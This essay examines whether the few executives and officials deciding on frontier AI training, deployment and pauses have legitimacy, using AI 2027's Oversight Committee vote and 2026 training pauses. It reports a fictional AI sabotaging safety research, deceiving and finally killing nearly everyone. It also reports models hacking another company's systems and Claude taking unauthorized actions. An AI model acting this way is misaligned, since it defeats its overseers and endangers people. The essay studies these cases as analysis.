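# The democratic legitimacy of a few people making humanity's critical AI decisions

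## What is being decided, who decides it, and what legitimacy means

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build AI systems that, by their own account, could cause a catastrophe. The heads of these companies and a small number of government officials decide whether to build the next system, whether to use it and whether to stop. Some of these choices are branch points, which send AI development down one of several paths and are hard or impossible to reverse. Political philosophers call the right to decide on other people's behalf legitimacy. The dispute is over whether a few people can hold that right over decisions that put everyone at risk, when almost nobody else has a say.

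### A vote of six to four

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most detailed pictures of a branch point, though a fictional one. It is a forecast written as a month-by-month story about the arrival of AI that outperforms people at everything. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and the team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In a note added to the website in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The date matters little here because the useful part of the story is its account of a meeting.

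In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has a system called Agent-4 that does AI research better than any human. It runs as 300,000 copies at about fifty times human thinking speed. The company's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that training gave it goals its developers did not intend. Agent-4 gets better at some safety research tasks when the researchers add random noise to it, as if it had been spending effort on sabotage. Probes of its internal activity keep flagging deception and takeover, but probes also give false alarms, so none of this is proof. The researchers want to shelve Agent-4 until they understand it. A Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is two months behind.

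Then a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo. The public is furious, and the White House also worries that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, so it amends an existing contract with the company to create an "Oversight Committee" of company leaders and several government employees. The worried researchers argue for stopping. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give China the lead. The chief executive feigns neutrality and offers a compromise of extra safety training and closer monitoring, with work continuing at almost full speed.

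Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings, and the committee votes 6–4 in both. In the "race" ending, six members vote to keep using Agent-4 inside the company. Quick fixes remove the warning signs without correcting the fault, and in 2030 an AI descended from Agent-4 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, six members vote to slow down and reassess. Researchers then gather enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down, and a tiny group of humans stays in control. The endings differ because two members change sides. Kokotajlo and colleagues prefer the second vote but recommend neither ending as a plan.

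### Decisions of the same shape in 2026

No real body matches that committee exactly, but real decisions have come to resemble its vote. A few people with information that outsiders lack choose how much danger to accept.

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after several of its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own. It had earlier maintained that it would not need to pause if people followed its safety guardrails (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed training of the company's next model by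 at least six weeks. No particular incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). It applies to pre-training, the first stage of building a model, which will not start before January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

Officials have both restrained AI companies and pushed them to keep going. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two of its models. President Donald Trump threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites his threat as an example of government by "strongman bursts".

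Five kinds of decisions are at stake: whether to train a system, deploy it internally, release it to customers, pause, and resume. Internal deployment is easy to overlook because outsiders can't see it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but the company counts only external release as deployment, so the British government never learns what it is running internally. The committee's vote also concerns only internal use. Resuming gets even less attention. A company that ends its own pause judges that its own repairs are good enough while competitors are gaining on it.

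The pauses of 2026 were probably not branch points, because each company could undo its choice within weeks, and has done so or will. But they show that, under present arrangements, the companies would also make the irreversible choice. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei rejects a general halt to AI development but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is reassuring as a statement of intent, but it leaves the company to judge whether a halt is needed and to carry it out. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of "ad-hoc decisions".

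### Legitimate, legal, popular, correct

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) defines authority as a right to rule, so its holder may tell others what to do and perhaps also force them to do it. Many people are obeyed without having that right. Philosophers call this effective or de facto authority, and the Oversight Committee has it, since OpenBrain's staff do what it votes for. Legitimacy in the normative sense is the right itself. For decisions about AI, the traditional definition needs to be widened slightly, so that legitimacy is the right to make a decision that binds *or endangers* others.

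A defender of OpenBrain could object that legitimacy is the wrong word, because theories of legitimacy grew up around states, which command and coerce. The committee gives no orders to anyone outside the company. It runs software on the company's own computers, and on this view it needs the public's permission no more than a bakery does. The objection has a precedent in John Stuart Mill's harm principle, by which society may restrict a person's liberty only where that person's actions harm others. But that principle doesn't protect a business that may kill outsiders, and as Austin notes, the AI companies themselves warn of a non-zero chance of human extinction. Some permission could therefore be needed, which is enough to make legitimacy the right word. It is harder to say how great a risk must be before it needs permission, and whether everyone whose interests are affected should have a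 say (the all-affected principle).

Legality is different from legitimacy. The committee rests on a contract between a government and a company. Even if the lawyers drafted it perfectly, a contract governs only its parties. It cannot waive anyone else's claim not to be put in danger, and most of the people whom Agent-4 endangers have never heard of it.

Public support for a decision does not give someone the right to make it, either. Austin cites polls in which 63% of Americans favour a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards can be put in place, and 86% would support independent safety standards even if they slowed development. On these figures, an executive who paused development would please most Americans. Austin calls it undemocratic for officials to substitute their own preferences for the public's, which is a fair complaint about responsiveness. But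 the poll respondents chose a policy without choosing who would carry it out, limiting what that person could do, or keeping a way to change their minds. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes as it does partly because of immense public pressure, but that pressure does not add to its mandate.

Correctness is the hardest to keep apart from legitimacy, because the stakes are so high that being right can look like the only thing that counts. The committee has the same members, rules and evidence in both endings. If legitimacy depended only on being correct, the committee would have had the right to decide in one ending but not the other, and nobody in the room could have known which ending they were in. Philosophers generally accept that either can exist without the other. John Rawls treats legitimacy as a weaker demand than justice, so a legitimate institution can still do unjust things.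 Philip Pettit holds that a state can also impose a just order in an inappropriate way and be illegitimate for that reason.

In the descriptive sense of the word, which comes from the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when the people living under it believe that it is. A clearer name for this is perceived legitimacy. A survey can measure it if it asks about the decider. The polls that Austin cites ask about policy, so they do not measure even this. Perceived legitimacy has practical value, since people tolerate decisions from those they think are entitled to make them, but it is also easy to manufacture. During the 2028 election campaign in the slowdown ending, the opposition candidate demands that Congress control the AI in place of an "unelected committee". The Vice President, who has described the committee only vaguely, as a group of experts, replies that Congress would be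 much too slow. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the public "is mostly mollified." A few months earlier, the public had received a superhuman AI system with secret instructions to improve public feeling about AI.

The political theorist David Beetham takes a position between Weber's and the purely normative one. He holds that a power relationship is legitimate if it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, whether or not they believe it is legitimate. By that test, the Vice President's success at the town halls does little to settle whether the committee is legitimate. We would have to ask what the voters would think of the committee if they knew about the instructions.

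### Procedures and results

What could give a decider the right? Theories differ over whether to look at how a decision comes about or at what it brings.

Rawls is the usual starting point for procedural accounts of legitimacy, although his test applies first to the framework within which decisions are made. In his liberal principle of legitimacy, political power is legitimate only when those who hold it act under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as reasonable and rational people, can endorse. A citizen can then lose a vote and still have no complaint about its legitimacy. Thomas Christiano has described a purer version, in which the results of fair democratic discussion and voting "are made legitimate by being the results of the procedure." The argument for this version is that people disagree deeply about which outcomes are good and share no standard for settling the matter,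 so all they can have in common is a fair way of deciding. In later work Christiano ties this to equality. As *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) summarises it, institutions must treat people as equals in ways that those people can recognise.

David Estlund objects that flipping a coin is also fair, so fairness alone cannot explain what is special about democracy. The proceduralist's best reply is that a vote gives everyone an equal say, while a coin flip gives them only an equal chance. By that standard, the Oversight Committee falls short because it gives an equal say only to its ten members. The four who lose a six-to-four vote have no grievance against the majority, but the other eight billion people have no vote at all, and no degree of fairness within the committee makes up for that.

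Instrumentalists, by contrast, hold that an arrangement is legitimate if it produces good enough results. Richard Arneson and Steven Wall argue that if giving up some political equality brought a society closer to an ideal egalitarian distribution overall, the loss would not undermine legitimacy. Joseph Raz's version concerns authority, which he argues is normally justified if the people under it would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by following their own judgement. It is easy to argue for the committee on these grounds, because everyone has a strong reason to avoid extinction and the members have had briefings that nobody else has had.

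When the committee votes, there are no results yet by which to judge its decision. Rost, in a paper on whether a superintelligent AI could ever govern legitimately, observes that Raz's approach requires people only to assess an authority's track record, not to understand its reasoning. But a body facing an unprecedented decision, which it may never face again, has no track record. The instrumentalist must therefore guess how well the committee is likely to do from facts about its members, such as what they know and what they stand to gain. Several of them run the company that would lose its lead in a slowdown.

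According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ross Mittiga and Fabienne Peter have both asked whether undemocratic decisions can be legitimate when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence for what to do is robust enough, and the democratic process is failing to act. If they can, the committee would meet the condition about the threat but not the one about evidence, since its own experts are split and the vote is 6–4. As for democratic failure, Congress in the story is issuing subpoenas in the same month as the vote, and although it may be slow, nobody has asked it to decide.

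Many philosophers hold mixed views of legitimacy that require both a fair procedure and tolerable results. Whatever one's theory, a decision at a branch point has to be judged mostly by its procedure, because that is all anyone can inspect before the damage is done.

### Executives and officials

An executive holds no public office. A company's owners, through its board, authorize the chief executive to direct its staff and property, but they cannot give the executive more authority than they have themselves. A public official, by contrast, holds office under one country's law and can claim to act for the people of that country, but not for people elsewhere.

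In a footnote, *AI 2027* imagines how a President might talk himself into seizing control of the AI. He thinks of the chief executive, "Nobody voted for him." That is true, but nobody in Europe or India voted for the President either. In the story, European leaders demand a pause and India, Israel, Russia and China join them, though none of them has a seat on the committee.

Executives and officials who decide together do not gain humanity's permission by combining the permissions they hold separately. Sharing the decision can even weaken the officials' claim to make it. If executives and officials vote as equals, a majority made up largely of executives can outvote the only members who hold public office, and the decision is still made in the government's name. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not give the split among the committee's original ten members, but in the slowdown ending it later has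 five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President.

The real arrangements in 2026 keep the two groups more separate, with no obvious gain. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has publicly defended a trade-off between harm and benefit, and Austin writes, "Nobody elected Altman to make that choice." The heads of the leading companies signed an accord at the White House in September, but it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate testing and incident reports. They say they modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the American securities industry's self-regulator. Austin objects that a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the financial body, while no agency oversees the AI one.

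### Four questions for the committee

Democracies give large powers to central bankers, judges and regulators, who are mostly unelected, so being unelected is not in itself the defect. Rost explains that this can work because the legislature or the electorate can monitor the people to whom it has delegated power, assess how they perform, and take the power back. Delegation of this kind is one form of authorization, an act or procedure by which people give someone the right to decide for them within a stated scope. Four questions test whether authorization has taken place: who grants the authority, over whom, for which decision, and how it can be withdrawn.

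An instrumentalist may find these questions loaded, since a theory based on results does not require anyone to grant authority. But someone who cares only about results should still want limits on scope and a means of withdrawal, because they help people contain and correct mistakes. The fact that somebody has to decide does not entitle these ten people to do it, even though a committee that includes officials is very likely better than OpenBrain's chief executive deciding alone. The philosopher John Simmons makes a similar distinction about states. Showing that having a state is better than having none justifies states in general, but it does not give any particular state the right to rule, which Simmons thinks requires the actual consent of its citizens.

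The White House and OpenBrain give the committee its authority by amending a contract. Congress passes no law to create it. The public hears about it afterwards, in an announcement that OpenBrain had been out of control and that the government has established much-needed oversight.

A contract like that can put the committee in charge of a company's staff and machines, but the vote on Agent-4 affects everyone alive. In the slowdown ending, the members eventually notice this gap when they discuss whether the AI's guiding document should balance everyone's interests equally. They ask whether "everyone" means all humans or just Americans, then mostly avoid the subject because they have more pressing matters to deal with.

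The contract also doesn't limit the committee's authority to a particular decision. It sets up a "joint management committee", and "management" can cover many kinds of decision. The members start with the use of one system, then approve changes to the goals of future systems, advise the President on a strategy of defeating China, and settle how much help each political party may have from a superhuman campaign adviser. No one outside the committee ever extends its remit to cover these decisions.

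The arrangement is weakest on withdrawal. The White House could presumably amend the contract again. OpenBrain's employees have some leverage, since their protests stop the White House from replacing the chief executive. The safety researchers who lose the vote in the race ending have no recourse. Ordinary Americans have an election in November 2028, thirteen months after the vote. In the race ending that is too late, because December 2027 is the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future. In the slowdown ending the election comes in time, but the committee decides what AI help each side gets. Its members include the President and several allies but few supporters of the opposition candidate, though enough of them vote to keep the contest fair.

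## Imposing a catastrophic risk on people who have not agreed to it

The people whom a committee like OpenBrain's endangers can object that nobody asked them. Daily Maverick quotes a podcast guest who says that "six people are determining the future for eight billion people without their consent." *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, a 2026 opinion piece in Truthdig, compares AI executives to the head of a Toronto fertiliser company who announces a new compound that might spontaneously explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would rush to stop and arrest that person, it argues, yet AI executives make more alarming predictions about their own products and carry on.

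Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. It is wrong to impose a serious risk of death on people unless they have agreed to it or there is a sufficient justification for going ahead without their agreement.
2. A company that trains or deploys a dangerous AI system imposes such a risk on everyone.
3. Most of those people have not agreed.
4. The company has no sufficient justification.
5. So the company wrongs them, even if nobody ever gets hurt.

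The claim about justification raises most of the philosophical difficulty, but popular versions of the argument cover it only briefly. The conclusion also needs some defence, because it is not obvious that someone can wrong you without harming you.

### A wrong without a harm

Suppose A puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at B, who is asleep, and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and B never finds out. Smith uses this case in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition* to show that a person can have a complaint without being injured or frightened. A's enjoyment, however great, could not justify the act, a bystander could have used force to prevent it, and a court could punish A afterwards. These are usually signs that a right has been violated, and the obvious candidate is a right not to have other people put us at risk.

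If that is correct, the members wrong the rest of humanity when they vote to keep using Agent-4, and this would be true even if Agent-4 had turned out to be harmless.

In *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, Placani (2017) defends the stronger claim that a risk can itself be a harm, because imposing it can deny the victim's moral status. But she limits her argument to people who raise the chance of a harm in order to bring it about, and AI executives are not trying to kill everyone. Still, the intention to harm can't be all that matters. Smith imagines a man whose toaster is broken. Someone offers him a slice of toast if he will play a very low-risk version of Russian roulette on a sleeping person. He only wants the toast, but he still acts almost as badly as someone who does it for the thrill. An executive who foresees a risk and accepts it is in a similar position, although the benefits of AI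 may be much larger.

### How large is a 1% risk?

A 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive amounts to 82 million expected deaths. That number is an average of two outcomes, a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everyone does. The 1% is only an illustration. Nobody knows how to calculate the real probability, and some people in the industry have given much higher estimates. Truthdig cites an estimate of 20% from Elon Musk.

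Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, calculated the expected deaths from running a particle collider. Before the US laboratory at Brookhaven switched on its new collider, two groups of physicists examined whether it could make a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of exotic matter that would absorb ordinary matter until it had consumed the Earth. One group used the observed rate of exploding stars to show that the chance was below 2 in 100 million over ten years, and described the experiment as safe. Kent multiplied that bound by the six billion people then alive and got up to 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would have authorised a collider that was certain to kill 120 people.

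The leader of a panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called this multiplication "absurd". For any one person, a risk of 2 in 100 million is tiny, about the same as an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. Kent's reply depends on the assumptions that a sensible society is averse to risk and that losing many lives at once is at least as bad as the same number of single deaths added together.

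The dispute hardly matters for AI, because a 1% risk is large for each person individually. Kent cites British rules that required the yearly risk of serious health effects from a nuclear waste site to stay below 1 in 100,000 for the people most exposed, and to be reduced further until it fell below 1 in a million. A 1% risk of death is a thousand times the higher of those figures. Kent also extends the rules to a catastrophe. If the yearly risk of killing about five people must not exceed one in a million, a consistent limit for killing six billion would be roughly 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> a year. Counting future generations would lower the limit to about 1 in 10<sup>22</sup>.

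| Chance of killing everyone | Origin of the figure | Expected deaths among 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Illustration for AI | 82 million |
| 3 in 1 million | Limit that Arthur Compton reportedly set for the first atomic bomb tests | 24,600 |
| 2 in 100 million | Upper bound for ten years of the Brookhaven collider | 164 |
| 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> a year | Kent's extension of British radiation rules | 0.000008 a year |

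This comparison is in one way too favorable to AI companies. AI developers themselves believe that their risk is real, while the collider figure is an upper limit on a risk that was probably zero, since most physicists found the theoretical case against killer strangelets convincing. But the comparison is also unfair to the companies, because AI might save lives on a large scale, whereas a collider produces knowledge of basic physics. Kent partly accepts this objection. He says that benefits can justify a risk but cannot make it negligible.

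Kent was just as worried about who sets the limit. Compton, a senior physicist on the wartime bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above 3 in a million. His colleague Hans Bethe later suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". At Brookhaven, one group of physicists said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", then withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it. As far as Kent knew, the laboratory never sought new government authorisation based on the corrected paper. He proposed that society agree on acceptable limits well before any risky experiment, with help from experts who have no stake in it, but AI companies have no such agreed limit.

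### If everyone has a veto

A strict consent rule would let any one of 8.2 billion people stop the committee, but it would also stop nearly everything else. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Sven Ove Hansson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, observes that any resident could forbid everyone else to drive through town, which would create "a society of stalemates." The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* makes the same point about necessary industries whose emissions disturb the neighbours, which would include many power stations.

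In 1974 Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights also violates them. He doubted that anyone could justify a threshold above which a risk needs consent. People who think that stealing a pin violates the owner's rights recognise no minimum size for a harm, so it is hard to see why they should recognise a minimum probability.

Thresholds also give strange results. Smith imagines A picking at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, and firing at B, who is asleep. The risk is below a threshold of, say, 1 in 500,000, but A still should not pull the trigger. In another case, which Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, with a 1-in-1,000 risk to one neighbour, or in a river, with a 1-in-a-million risk to each of a million people downstream. A threshold between those two figures favours the river,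 even though someone downstream will probably be harmed.

A 1% risk to every person is above any plausible threshold, so people who believe in thresholds can still object to it. If the risk were 1 in a million, they would have to say that nobody has a complaint, even though the expected death toll would be 8,200 and the deaths would all happen at once. Applying a threshold to each person's risk therefore allows objections to the AI risks that executives themselves describe, but could exclude objections to smaller risks that are still very bad.

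McCarthy holds that every imposed risk, however small, infringes a right, but that a good enough reason can make the infringement permissible. Critics reply that this makes rights very easy to override, since even making toast creates a slight fire risk for the neighbours, and wanting toast would be reason enough to impose it. On McCarthy's view, whether an AI company may impose a risk depends entirely on whether its reasons are good enough.

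Hansson's own solution is a fair exchange of risks. Each person has a right not to be put at risk, but others may override it when the risk is part of an equitable social system that works to that person's advantage. For example, you endanger me by driving, I may endanger you in the same way, and we both get to use the road. In a complicated society, the exchange must also cover different kinds of risks and benefits.

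For Hansson, total benefit isn't enough to justify imposing a risk, because the system has to work for each person exposed to it. AI development doesn't look much like such a system at present. A farmer in Malawi cannot expose Sam Altman to a comparable danger in return. She might still gain if AI brought her cheap medicine and higher crop yields, but someone would have to make sure those benefits reached her, and she has no way to insist on it.

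Driving is also a less helpful precedent for AI companies than it first appears, because public rules substitute for the unanimous consent that drivers could never get. Individual pedestrians have no veto, but legislatures set speed limits, license drivers and require insurance, and voters can replace the legislators.

Compensation is another part of many such bargains. Endörfer argues that when an activity is too beneficial to prohibit, requiring compensation for the harms it causes is likely to be an important part of a compromise. Compensation can work after a factory accident, but after extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive it. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* defends a related principle, on which it is wrong to impose a risk of reparable harm greater than anyone could realistically repair. Extinction cannot be repaired at all. Neither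 can a single road death, from the victim's point of view, so a principle of this kind needs some limit if it is not to prohibit ordinary activities such as driving. But after a road death, society can still support the family and redesign the junction.

The consent argument therefore can't require everyone's agreement, but it can require people who impose a grave risk to either get agreement or offer terms that are fair to each person, under rules that someone else has set.

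### Pausing has costs too

If AI would have led to new medicines, some people would die because of a pause they haven't agreed to. If every decision that could lead to deaths needed the consent of the people who might die, both pausing and continuing would be forbidden, and the argument from consent couldn't be used to choose between them.

The usual answer is that doing harm is different from allowing it. A company that deploys a dangerous system creates a new threat, while one that pauses leaves patients with the illnesses they already have. Most people accept that the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to rescue, and patients do not ordinarily have a right to have a particular company invent a cure for them. On this view, a company needs nobody's permission to pause its own work.

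The distinction is less secure when a government orders the pause. An official who prevents a willing rescuer from helping does more than stand by, so the official needs authority and a good reason, such as danger to third parties. On the other side, need can sometimes justify acting without consent. In McCarthy's example, someone who suddenly falls ill may take a life-saving drug from another person's large stockpile without asking. But the owner loses only some of the drug, whereas the bystanders in the AI case might lose their lives.

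People who reject the distinction will compare expected deaths, and the result depends largely on how much a pause would reduce the risk. About 60 million people die each year. If a one-year pause eliminated a 1% risk of extinction, it would save more expected lives than an AI that ended all death a year sooner. If the pause only reduced the risk from 1% to 0.9%, it would save 8.2 million expected lives, and good enough new medicines could save more than that.

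A pause might also let a more reckless competitor get ahead, as the executives in *AI 2027* argue about China. Even Nozick, who was close to treating rights as absolute, allowed that people might infringe them to avert what he called "catastrophic moral horror". But a company can't easily claim that exception for an AI system that might itself cause such a horror. It would need evidence that its rival's system was more dangerous than its own, and the committee's members have little such evidence.

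### Does using AI count as agreeing?

ChatGPT had 100 million active users two months after its launch, and some people conclude from this that the public has already consented to the risk. They are claiming tacit consent, which a person gives through conduct rather than words. John Locke thought that merely travelling on a country's highways was tacit consent to its government. David Hume replied that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying, since he can leave only by jumping into the sea.

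In *Objection 1*, an essay for Vox, Sigal Samuel (2024) gives several replies. Consent has to be informed, and much of the public knows little about the downsides of AI. People also use technology under pressure, for example because they fear falling behind at work. And agreeing to use a particular system is not the same as agreeing to the larger project of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would surpass humans in every domain.

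The reply about pressure is too broad by itself. Many people take a job because they need the money, and we still usually treat the contract as binding. The reply about ignorance gets weaker as the public learns more. The distinction between a product and a project is much stronger, because buying a train ticket doesn't commit the passenger to every railway the company may build later.

Even well-informed and enthusiastic use of AI doesn't show consent to this risk, because conduct can signal consent only if refusing would have made some difference. Someone who cancels a subscription faces the same danger from a rogue AI as someone who keeps it, and so do the billions of people who never had one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) describes people inside AI companies' ecosystems as having "no exit and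 no voice", and recommends making services portable so that users can leave. Portability would help dissatisfied customers, but it wouldn't let them escape the risk, just as Hume's passenger is on the ship whether or not he buys anything from the captain.

Another defence is that inventors have never needed the public's permission. Nobody voted on the printing press or the telegraph, and Henry Ford is credited, on doubtful evidence, with saying that the public would only have asked for faster horses. Samuel replies that consulting the public was hardly practical before mass communications, and that those inventions did not threaten to wipe out humanity. For the few technologies that did, governments negotiated agreements such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention.

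Samuel's precedents show that people can hold back a dangerous technology, but not that anyone asked the public first. The nuclear treaty came more than twenty years after the first bomb, and the public had no say in Compton's limit of 3 in a million before the first test. Samuel also mentions the moratorium on some genetic experiments that scientists organised around the 1975 Asilomar conference, but there the researchers restrained themselves, much as AI companies did in 2026. Still, the fact that earlier inventors didn't ask the public is no evidence that they were entitled not to, particularly where the stakes were comparable.

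### "What touches all"

Samuel ends with a Roman proverb, "What touches all should be decided by all," whose modern version is the all-affected principle. The principle avoids the veto problem because it gives people only a say in the decision. Each person might get one vote, for example, and the losers would have to accept the result.

The principle has a well-known difficulty, the boundary problem. Someone has to decide who belongs to the electorate before it can vote, so the electorate can't settle that question by voting. Who is affected also depends on which options are considered and which one wins. A natural fix is to include everyone whom any of the options might affect. This could produce an absurdly large electorate for a decision about a local bypass, but it clearly gives everyone a vote on a decision that may kill everyone.

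Foreigners are the easiest of the hard cases about consent. Americans are about 4% of humanity, and a 1% risk of extinction is the same for someone in Lagos as for someone in Ohio. *AGI and Democracy* (Lazar and Pascal, 2023) argues that safety rules are not enough and that democratic publics should first decide whether they want AGI at all. This would be much better than leaving the decision to a few companies. But if only one country's public gives the "democratic greenlight", it accepts a risk for billions of people who have no vote there. Satisfying the all-affected principle would take something closer to a global agreement, and even then many of the governments signing it would not have been chosen in free elections.

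More than two billion people are children, who have the most years to lose and cannot give informed consent. Parents make medical decisions for them, but a parent who accepts a risky operation is acting for one child, in that child's interests. An executive making decisions about AI has no such relationship with the children those decisions affect.

Future people can't be consulted. The British radiation rules that Kent cites require at least as much protection for them as for people alive now, which makes sense for nuclear waste because someone will be living near it. The principle is harder to apply to extinction, because then the future people would never exist. Kent asks for whom their absence would be a loss, and admits that the possible answers raise difficulties. Someone who never exists is not clearly affected by anything. But leaving such people out would mean ignoring what may be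 the largest loss of all, which Kent roughly estimates at 10<sup>17</sup> lives over the Earth's remaining billion years. Giving everyone alive a say would not settle what they owe to people who might come later.

### What an opinion poll can show

With no global vote, both sides turn to polls. Truthdig cites a 2026 Pew Research Center study in which half of US adults said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, while 10% were more excited than concerned. It concludes that if the public could vote on building ever more powerful AI, they would probably end it. That doesn't follow, because the question was about daily life, and a person can worry about a technology without wanting to abolish it. The poll on a pause that Austin cites is more relevant, but that pause was meant to allow time for safeguards.

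Few surveys cover who should decide. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered US voters and about 120 AI researchers, "In your opinion, who should manage risks from advanced AI?" More than half of each group preferred international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations. Only about 26% of the voters and 15% of the researchers chose technology companies. The voters also wanted slower development than the researchers did. The researchers who answered may not be typical, since the team emailed 8,000 to get its sample, and opinions may have changed since. But the result is relevant to perceived legitimacy because it covers who should make the decisions as well as what the policy should be.

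Even a perfect poll would not amount to consent. Consent changes what someone else is allowed to do to you, and people who answer a pollster don't think they are giving that permission. A sample also can't give it for the rest of the population. Even if 95% of patients would accept an operation, a surgeon must still ask the next patient before operating. The pollster also chooses the question and the options. Lazar and Pascal make a similar point about companies that invite the public's views on their models. They argue that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control", because whoever accepts the inputs still controls the agenda.

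For the same reason, a hostile poll counts as evidence but not as a veto, and it is mainly useful against deciders who claim public support. Better-informed opinions, such as those people form after studying a question together, would be better evidence, but they would not be consent either.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". By making public buy-in a separate condition, the signatories recognised that scientists can't accept a risk on everyone else's behalf, however sure they are that it is small. But they did not say how to measure buy-in, how much would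 be enough, or which public had to give it. A poll of Americans, for example, would leave out the other 96% of humanity.

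## Whether people would accept the risk if they were asked

An unconscious man with internal bleeding will die without an operation, but the operation might also kill him. The surgeon can't ask him, so she operates, and nearly everyone thinks she is right to. The usual explanation is that he would have agreed. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, meaning the agreement people would give under stated conditions if they were asked. A company that wants to deploy a dangerous AI system could try the same defence, arguing that most people have not agreed to the risk but perhaps would if they understood what AI could do for them.

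The patient's case is easy because he can't answer, he would die if the surgeon waited for him to wake up, and she is acting only for him. She also has to go by his values, even if they are unusual. If he carries a card saying that he is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses blood transfusions, she can't give him one just because most patients would want it.

### Agreements that nobody made

Political philosophers have used hypothetical agreement on a much larger scale. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They wouldn't know their own class, talents or generation, so they couldn't rig the rules in favour of the old or the young.

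Rawls designed the veil of ignorance for a society's basic institutions, and it gives no clear answer about a gamble on AI. He thought that people behind it would be very cautious and choose the arrangement with the least bad worst case, partly because they would have no reliable probabilities. They would also worry about later generations, since they might belong to one. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar device but assumed that the choosers would give themselves an equal chance of being anyone and pick whatever offered the best prospects on average. They might well accept a gamble that Rawls's choosers would refuse. Anyone who appeals to what people would choose in ignorance has to decide how cautious those people are, and that decision largely determines the answer.

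In T. M. Scanlon's version, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), people know who they are. He holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that would permit it. Requiring the rejection to be reasonable removes the individual veto that makes a strict consent rule unworkable, because a person's objection fails if someone else has a stronger objection to the alternative. Scanlon compares objections one person at a time, so a million sore throats can't together outweigh one death.

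Contractualists disagree about whether to judge risky acts by people's prospects beforehand or by how they end up. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends looking at prospects. In one of his examples, a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. If everyone gets the second vaccine, about 1,000 children will die, yet it is arguably the better bet for each child, and a parent thinking only of her own child could choose it. On Frick's view, a government may therefore choose it too.

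Philosophers call this position ex ante contractualism. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* defines it as the view that we should satisfy the strongest individual claim, where a claim's strength depends on a policy's expected value for that person beforehand. Rüger rejects it and thinks contractualists should judge risks ex post, by how people end up. Critics also object that the ex ante test depends too much on ignorance of who will be harmed. If a genetic test identified the 1,000 children, each of them would have a very strong objection to the second vaccine, even though the number of deaths would be the same.

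With the vaccine, some children almost certainly die so that others can walk normally, but if an AI system kills everyone, nobody has gained at the victims' expense. This weakens one of the usual ex post complaints, though people of different ages still have very different amounts to gain and lose.

### How much risk is worth taking?

Suppose a woman has L years left to live. If an AI system works, she will have M years instead, and if it fails, she dies at once. With a risk of failure p, building it gives her (1 − p) × M years on average. That is better than never building it if

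p < 1 − L/M.

The table gives this limit for two values of M. The first, 80 years, is roughly the current life expectancy at birth in rich countries. The second, 1,400 years, comes from a paper by Nick Bostrom discussed below.

| Years left without AI | Highest acceptable risk if success gives 80 years | Highest acceptable risk if success gives 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87.5% | 99.3% |
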